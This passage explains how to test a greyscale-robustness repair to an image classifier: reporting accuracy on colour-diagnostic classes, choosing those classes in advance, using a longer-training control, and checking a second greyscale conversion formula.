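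Average accuracy can hide the damage a repair does to some classes. Suppose 10% of the test photographs belong to colour-diagnostic classes, and a repair lowers colour accuracy on them from 90% to 70% but raises it from 80% to 82% on the rest. Overall colour accuracy falls only from 81.0% to 80.8%. The tester should therefore report accuracy in both colour and greyscale, for all classes together and for the colour-diagnostic classes alone.

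The tester needs to choose the colour-diagnostic classes before seeing the results. One way is to train a simple classifier on only the average colours of each training photograph and take the classes it recognises best. Results on these classes show whether the repair has made the model ignore useful colour. Their greyscale accuracy may stay low even after a good repair, because some of them look alike without colour. A realistic target is the accuracy that a model of the same design reaches on them when trained on greyscale images.

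The comparison also needs a control that receives the same amount of extra training on unaltered photographs. Otherwise, the tester may mistake the effect of longer training for the effect of the repair. Both versions need several runs, but fewer may be enough if the models start from pre-trained weights. For the flower networks, fine-tuning reduced the spread between runs in greyscale from 4.8 points to 1.4.

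Testing with a second conversion formula checks whether the repair works beyond the formula used in training. A model trained on grey images made with BT.601 luma should be almost as accurate on those made with the plain average of red, green and blue. The developer also has to reset any confidence threshold, because training on altered images may change how confident the model is.
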